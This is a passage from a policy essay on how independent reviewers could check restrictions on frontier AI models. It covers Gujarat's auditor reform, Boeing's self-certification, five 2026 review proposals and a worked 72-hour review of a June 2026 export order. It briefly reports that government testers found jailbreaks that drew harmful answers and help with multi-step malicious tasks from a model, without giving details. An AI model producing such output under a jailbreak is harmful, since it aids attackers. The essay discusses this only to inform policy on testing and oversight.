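Rasser argues that the June order was a case of capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set it off and nobody independent checked the claim. The competitor, Amazon, is an awkward example of a rival because it has invested in Anthropic. Rasser's wider aim is to answer people who fear that industry or politicians would capture any new review agency. He thinks that risk is strictly smaller than in a system where outcomes depend on which chief executive can phone which secretary. This may be too optimistic,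 because a permanent agency gives lobbyists a fixed target, and a captured agency's rulings would carry more authority than a phone call. Whether the risk is smaller depends on how well Congress protects the agency.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on protecting reviewers comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment, the regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants under the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

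Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new rules applied to audits for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they did not compete with the auditors for business.
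- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and "particles" are the soot and dust in boiler fumes.

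| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

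Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

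The share of pollution readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

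### What carries over to AI auditors

The experiment shows that reviewers' honesty can depend heavily on who appoints them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. Auditors filed false reports under Gujarat's old rules, even though audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban auditors for false reporting.

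The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so it is harder to tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. If the pool had paid auditors more without checking their readings, they could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants.

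A second team can check some of a reviewer's findings about a frontier model, just as it can remeasure a factory's emissions. It could repeat a test of whether a jailbreak works, or recheck a sample of applications to see whether the developer applied its admission criteria evenly. But two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a restriction is justified, so a bonus for agreeing with the second team on that question would reward conformity.

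Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. By contrast, few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Choosing at random among three or four evaluators would still stop a developer from picking its favourite, but would not help much if they all needed that developer's goodwill to test its next model. AI evaluators also need longer than a few days to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client.

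The plants cleaned up because a regulator that could impose real penalties would see the reports. No authority penalises a developer for restricting a model without justification, so more truthful audits of access decisions might change very little.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, delegates some of this work to Boeing. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet FAA rules, while Boeing continues to pay them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examined how this arrangement worked for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

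Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

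In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2016 a representative warned colleagues about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the two crashes. Boeing did not properly address the warning, and the representative did not pass it on to the FAA.

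Boeing's own records help explain this silence. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was under intense commercial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

The committee also found capture inside the FAA, where managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report safety problems.

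The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the FAA disputed its broader conclusion. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes the agency saying its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". Good Morning America reported that the FAA's head had earlier told Congress the system was not broken, though he conceded that it could improve.

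Capture was only one of several causes. Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond, and FAA offices communicated badly with each other. The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know that the company had just made the software more powerful. The FAA's own engineers might have missed the flaw even without delegation. But the committee documented repeated failures to pass on safety information, not all of which broke the FAA's rules.

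An embedded evaluator at an AI developer could end up in a similar position to the representative who gave the 2016 warning. Competence and inside access are not enough if the evaluator reports problems only to the company. The evaluator also needs an employer that the developer cannot pressure and a duty to report problems to an outside body.

### Appointing and paying reviewers

The Gujarat results are the best evidence for having someone other than the reviewed party choose the reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own embedded evaluators. A public body could instead pick an auditor at random from an accredited list. If a government department had imposed the restriction, a court or Congress's own auditor could run the selection. Random selection is safer than appointment because the official in charge doesn't decide who is picked.

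Reviewers' funding should also come from a source that the parties cannot cut off. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Rasser wants Congress to fund a review agency from taxes instead of industry fees. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year, compared with the roughly $30 million in total it has received since 2024. Tax funding would end the agency's financial dependence on developers but increase its dependence on politicians. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers, fixed by law for several years, would give both groups less control over the funding. The levy would have to cover computing power, or reviewers would still need computing credits from developers.

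Fixed terms of office protect reviewers from dismissal, a real risk given that the White House removed a CAISI director after four days. Rasser proposes staggered terms, so that a new administration could not replace all of an agency's leaders at once. However, fixed terms protect reviewers only as far as the law enforces them. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, before their terms had ended.

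*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving in either direction between a reviewer and a company it reviews. These should weaken a reviewer's hope of being rewarded immediately with a job at the company, but there is less evidence for them than for random assignment. They would not have helped at Boeing, where the representatives already worked for the company. They may also discourage people from becoming reviewers in a field with few other employers.

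### Checking the reviewers

Having several reviewers helps only if the reviewed party cannot choose among them. Under Gujarat's old rules, dozens of firms competed for clients, which gave auditors an incentive to build a reputation for leniency. A plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. Rasser's proposal for several competing, accredited evaluators would therefore need standard terms and an outside party to assign evaluators, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one.

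Two reviewers who examine the same case separately can be more useful than one. The American and British institutes got different results on Mythos Preview, which showed outsiders that the choice of test mattered. If only one institute had reviewed the model, it could have presented its result as the whole answer.

Reviewers should also have to publish their reasons, which makes favours harder to hide because outsiders can compare each explanation with earlier rulings. Rasser would require unclassified findings even when some of the evidence stays secret. But published findings help only if somebody reads and uses them. In Gujarat, auditors submitted detailed reports every year, and the regulator gave most of them only a cursory review because it did not trust the readings.

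The evidence for outside inspection is stronger. The colleges' repeat visits were central to the Gujarat reform, and tentative evidence suggests they mattered on their own. Auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher pay reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit.

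An inspector of access reviews could give a second team the original files from a random fifth of the decisions, without the first reviewer's conclusions. If the first reviewer upheld far more restrictions than the second team would have, the inspector would have grounds to investigate. The inspector should check decisions to lift restrictions as well as decisions to uphold them, since a reviewer might also approve dangerous releases. Rasser would give a similar job to the Government Accountability Office and make the agency's legal authority expire unless Congress renewed it. Inspectors can also be captured. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had run longer than two years.

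### If the rules exclude the experts

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave a review body with few people who understand frontier models. If Hatheway is right that most qualified researchers work for the laboratories, a rule against recent industry employment would exclude most of the field. A long cooling-off period would also leave the remaining candidates with outdated knowledge, because models and safeguards change within months. An independent reviewer who did not understand how jailbreaks work would have to believe whichever side explained them better.

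One response is to increase the number of independent experts. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing resources and stable funding. Rasser would let a review agency pay more than ordinary civil-service salaries and borrow staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. But new institutes would take years to build, and borrowed security officials might favour the government's own use of a model.

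*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations that lack some of the necessary skills should subcontract or form consortia, and that auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships. A lead auditor with no ties to the developer could then hire a specialist for a narrow technical question and tell readers about the specialist's past employers. Disclosure lets readers look harder at the parts of a report that a bias might affect, though it does not remove the bias.

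In the Gujarat experiment, the same firms became more truthful when somebody else assigned them, paid them and checked their readings. A review system can therefore hire capable people with some industry history, provided it changes the conditions under which they work. These changes are less likely to correct a shared outlook, because evaluators who sincerely overestimate a danger will do so whoever pays them. A panel would therefore also need some members from outside AI safety, such as people who run hospital networks or study competition.

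The rules can also depend on what a person does in a particular case, as they do on research-ethics boards. An access panel could ask a former Anthropic engineer to explain how Fable's safeguards worked, and let the other side question her, but not let her vote on Anthropic's restriction.

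## What a reviewer can order, and by when

If an honest and well-informed panel had found the June order against Anthropic unjustified, its finding would have helped users only if the Commerce Department had to obey it and it came before 30 June. A reviewer therefore needs powers and deadlines as well as independence. Several authors proposed such powers and deadlines in 2026, and they disagree most about what should happen when a deadline passes without a ruling.

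### From publishing a finding to reversing a decision

A reviewer could have any of six powers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Effect on a restriction | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | Users learn that the reasons were weak | Users learn of the danger, and so may attackers |
| Recommend | The decision-maker can refuse, but has to do so openly | The same |
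| Send back for reasons | The decision-maker must explain; users usually wait meanwhile | The developer must explain; the model usually stays in use |
| Impose conditions | Some users get access, for example with extra logging | The developer adds a filter or removes a capability |
| Suspend | Users get access until the final ruling | The developer switches off a hosted model until the final ruling |
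| Reverse | Access returns | The developer withdraws the model, but downloaded copies remain |

Even the weaker powers can be useful. Commerce's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, so an order to state them within a day would have let the company start working on a fix. But an official required to give reasons may just write better ones for the same decision while the model stays offline.

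A reviewer can also have a strong power and never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that someone can review those too.

A reviewer would probably impose conditions more often than reverse a decision outright. Rasser proposes remedies that get stricter as the risk grows. A developer would patch a narrow jailbreak and monitor use of the model. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the developer would narrow access and keep fuller logs. If people could bypass the safeguards around a high-risk capability, restrictions would apply until the developer fixed those safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

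The reviewer has to judge how serious a jailbreak is before choosing a remedy, but the industry has no agreed way to do this. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These are sensible criteria, but the companies that would have to obey a reviewer shouldn't also decide what score triggers an order.

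### Undoing a restriction and undoing a release

A reviewer should hear a dispute over downloadable weights before publication, because nobody can collect the copies if it wrongly approves their release. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with cars, which a manufacturer must be able to trace and recall. They argue that when a decision is irreversible, control means preventing or limiting it beforehand. A mistake about a hosted model is easier to correct, since a reviewer that wrongly keeps one offline can let it back online the next week.

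Releasing a hosted model is easier to undo because the developer can switch the model off, but a criminal keeps any working exploit he has already obtained from it.

Lifting a restriction does not give users and developers back the time they lost. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, explains in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If a developer wins its appeal in the fourth month, its model may already be outdated. Ball also argues that developers need large-scale use to learn how to improve their safeguards. If he is right, a restriction can prevent a developer from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it.

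Officials who want to restrict a model can therefore succeed by delaying. The government asked OpenAI to wait before releasing GPT-5.6, which delayed the open launch by about two weeks without the government having to refuse a release.

### When the deadline passes

If time runs out, a default rule can end the restriction, keep it in force, or send the case to someone else. Ending the restriction automatically gives officials a strong reason to test their claim quickly, but it also gives the developer a reason to withhold evidence until the deadline passes. The clock should therefore stop while a developer refuses to hand over evidence. It should stop for few other reasons, because permitted pauses can easily stretch a 90-day limit, as they do in export licensing.

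The right default when a reviewer misses the deadline also depends on what the reviewer is judging. If the government has restricted a hosted model, access should return, since officials can ask for a new order if they find better evidence. A developer should wait to release downloadable weights, but a court should be able to take over the case so that a slow reviewer cannot block publication indefinitely.

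A developer's own restriction needs a different rule. It would be reckless to force Anthropic to offer a model it believed to be dangerous just because a panel missed a deadline. The reviewer could instead publish the developer's reasons and say that nobody has confirmed them yet. This would put some pressure on the developer without giving anyone access by accident.

Legislators also need to know how long a competent review takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. They warn that a review's length does not determine its quality. Still, actual review times would be a better basis for a deadline than a round number.

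### Five proposals

Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. If it received a credible report of an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to examine the claim before issuing a temporary order. It would then get independent validation and publish a written ruling within 30 days. Courts could review the agency's orders, which would lapse if it missed its deadlines.

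He puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. In June the burden shifted to Anthropic. Commerce's public case for the controls began with one jailbreak, but when the department lifted them, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A company that needs approval has to show that its whole product is safe, which is much harder than answering one accusation.

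Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough for the agency because it would only check a particular claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. Some evidence suggests that a small team can learn a lot in that time. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Xander Davies of the UK institute, whose team found within a few hours a jailbreak that made Fable give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. But finding a jailbreak is easier than showing that none exists, so a reviewer should be more cautious about a negative result.

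The Atlantic Council article would set a stricter standard for emergency orders. The government could suspend public access to a model already in use only after a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would get the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. BIS could enforce a restriction only if CAISI had made a written finding.

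This standard would have blocked the June order, since officials had not publicly identified any continuing harm. It might also block a justified order. If testers found that a public model could shut down hospitals, the government would have to wait until someone used it that way before restricting it. A better test would cover serious harm that is likely to happen soon. The 30-day expiry would have made no difference to the June controls, which lasted 18 days, but the notice to Congress would have arrived in time to be useful.

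De Mooy proposes making release the default. A pre-release review would have a fixed maximum length, after which the developer could go ahead unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another government authority. If the reviewing authority failed to report on its work, an inspector general or Congress would have to be notified.

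Her rule would have helped OpenAI in June, because the White House would have had to end its review of GPT-5.6 by a known date or cite a law that allowed it to continue. But officials could still pressure a developer to agree to an extension, and the developer might call its consent voluntary.

Ball would examine whole companies instead of individual models, partly because developers change models so often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In his 2026 essay, Ball also considers making certification compulsory or buying only from certified companies.

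Ball's audit proposal could prevent some disputes. He argues officials currently refuse releases because they have no standard that would make them comfortable saying yes. But he sets no deadline or appeal for a company that the government has restricted. The auditors would initially check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so an overcautious developer could pass easily. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, though he presented the proposal as his own.

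Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each developer with the power to stop any action on a published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior employee, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive.

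The paper's plan for the independent body is less clear. It suggests that only this body could extend an emergency stop, but in its outline the body would judge developers' written answers about who controls decisions, without inspecting models. The body would take up to eight weeks to publish its first judgements. It would need technical staff and much faster procedures before it could sensibly extend a stop. For now the paper asks developers only to publish their arrangements, and leaves the contracts and laws for later.

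| Proposal | What starts a review | Deadline | Burden of proof | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | Planned release, or a credible acute threat | 30 days; in an emergency 72 hours, then a written ruling within 30 days | Government | From a patch to an emergency order | Courts |
| Atlantic Council | Broad, ongoing harm from a model in use | Notice to Congress in 48 hours; expiry after 30 days without new evidence | Government | Restriction by BIS | Public procedure, details open |
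| De Mooy | Model meets published criteria | Fixed maximum, then release | Government, if it wants to continue | One of five outcomes | Another government authority |
| Ball | Developer seeks certification | None set | Developer | Loss of certification | None set |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | An action on the published stop list | Limits at each step, lengths open | Left open | Stop | Fast appeal, details open |

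None of the five would let a hospital challenge its exclusion from Project Glasswing. They are mainly about when somebody may stop a developer, and only the developer has a clear right to object.

### The case against a binding reviewer

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a model earns most of its money in three months, a 30-day review before release could make its developer lose a third of that period. Rasser expects the review to run alongside the developer's own testing and add little time. That is plausible for a planned launch, but less so for an urgent update, such as a new version with better safeguards.

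A reviewer with a veto could also restrict speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection, but does not rule out regulation. The US Supreme Court considered a similar veto in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), and struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, and must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Even if courts decide that access to a model isn't speech, these are good rules for any panel that can keep something from the public.

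Restrictions can also send customers to foreign competitors. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu announced a new open-weight model within a day of the June order, and that its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. Investors may have been reacting to the new model as well as the order. Neither the US government nor an American reviewer could have withdrawn Zhipu's weights.

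Finally, a single powerful office would attract political pressure from a president or large company that wanted to stop a rival's model, and the protections against capture can fail. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that even a vetting system created by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals, which the White House's process barely does. The Atlantic Council's division of work between CAISI and BIS would help a little, but both are part of the Commerce Department.

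These objections apply mainly to a reviewer that can block releases. A reviewer that could only narrow or lift government restrictions would not add another veto. If captured, it could still leave a bad order in place or lift a good one, but it could not shut down a model on its own. Ordering a developer to admit a particular user would be more intrusive. It would be safer to order the developer to reconsider the user's application by a fixed date, using the same criteria it had applied to others.

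### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone claims that a jailbreak has unlocked a dangerous capability in a hosted model. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the daily harm if it is real and access stays open, and C the daily loss from restricting the model. Keeping the model open causes an expected harm of p × H per day, so officials should restrict it while p × H exceeds C. In an invented example where H = 4C, they should restrict it while p is above 0.25.

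If p starts at 0.30, a restriction is only just justified. Suppose a reviewer has a careful test that detects 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. Out of 1,000 similar claims, 300 would be real and 700 false. The test would give 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so after a positive result p = 270/340, or about 0.79, and the restriction should stay. It would miss 30 real dangers and clear 630 false claims, so after a negative result p = 30/660, or about 0.045, and the restriction should end.

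A hurried reviewer might miss half the real dangers. With the same rate of false alarms, a negative result would leave p at 150/780, or about 0.19, which is still low enough to lift the restriction. But if the possible harm were more than about 5.2 times the loss from restricting, officials should keep the restriction even after a negative result, so the hurried test could not change the decision.

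A slower test can still be worth waiting for. Suppose keeping the restriction costs C per day and leaving a real danger open costs 4C. Officials who follow the careful test restrict the model in 34% of cases and leave a real danger open in 3%, at an average daily cost of 0.34C + 0.03 × 4C = 0.46C. With the hurried test, those rates are 22% and 15%, and the average daily cost is 0.22C + 0.15 × 4C = 0.82C. Suppose also that the hurried test takes three days, the careful one takes 30, the model stays offline until the first result, and the decision matters for 90 days. The total cost is then about 74C if officials use only the hurried test and 58C if they wait for the careful one.

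| Procedure | Average cost over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Keep the restriction without a test | 90C |
| Hurried test only | 3C + 87 × 0.82C ≈ 74C |
| Careful test only | 30C + 60 × 0.46C ≈ 58C |
| Hurried test, then the careful one | 3C + 27 × 0.82C + 60 × 0.46C ≈ 53C |

This supports Rasser's idea of a quick check followed by a fuller ruling. If the model would be outdated in less than about 43 days, the hurried test alone would also beat the careful test alone. The calculation assumes that officials can stop the harm by closing access again, so it does not apply to published weights. In a real dispute, the two sides would also argue about p, H and C, but a reviewer could require each to state and defend its estimates.

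### June 2026 under a 72-hour review

Suppose Congress had already created Rasser's agency, with far more staff than CAISI has, and the agency had tested Fable before its launch. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce would have sent its claim to the agency instead of sending Anthropic a letter, and the agency would have had to rule by 5:21 pm on Monday.

Rasser's temporary order comes after the 72-hour review, so Fable would stay online over the weekend. The statute could let the agency impose a milder condition in the meantime. Anthropic's filters already blocked some harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and the agency could tell the company to widen that margin until Monday. Programmers would find Fable more annoying to use, and nobody would know until Saturday whether the change stopped Amazon's technique, but most users would keep access.

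The review could then proceed as follows:

- On Friday evening, Commerce states in writing which capability it thinks the jailbreak unlocks and what restriction it wants. The agency sends Anthropic a summary and contacts an engineer whom the company must keep on call.
- That night, Amazon gives the agency its exact prompts and Fable's answers. Anthropic provides access to Fable and Mythos 5, with and without safeguards.
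- On Saturday, the agency's testers repeat Amazon's technique on Fable and try the same tasks on models already on sale.
- On Sunday, a second team from outside the government tries to extend the technique to more serious attacks.
- On Monday morning, Commerce and Anthropic comment on the draft findings. The agency's leaders rule that afternoon.

A national-security review shouldn't depend on whether one executive is available, and the on-call engineer would have avoided one of that Friday's disputes. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that officials claimed they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said Amodei joined the discussions about 75 minutes after officials first contacted him, and that Anthropic had offered other executives in the meantime.

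Sunday's work would matter most because Anthropic's later comparison with weaker models did not show what a skilled attacker could do with Amazon's technique. If the second team got no further than Amazon, the agency would treat the jailbreak as narrow and order Anthropic to patch it and monitor for misuse. The real dispute ended with a similar fix.

If the second team did unlock Mythos's most dangerous abilities, the agency could order Anthropic to take Fable offline for the public, including Americans, while vetted partners kept Mythos 5. Anthropic could get the order lifted by showing that a new filter worked. If the agency did not decide by Monday evening, the weekend condition would lapse, and Commerce would need new evidence to start again.

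Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic met Commerce officials for talks that Monday, when both models had already been offline for three days. Under the review, Anthropic would instead have received a ruling that day, which it could have challenged in court.

The agency would have until mid-July to publish its full ruling. By then a patch might have settled the practical dispute, but other developers would still learn what evidence the government needed and which safeguards had satisfied the agency. OpenAI could have used that information in its discussions over GPT-5.6.

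Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would deploy the models, which the weekend's tests would not address. To judge that claim, cleared members of the agency would have to read the government's intelligence and ask why a restriction on specific users wouldn't be enough. If Commerce could not produce the intelligence by Monday, the agency should refuse a wider restriction based on that risk until it did.
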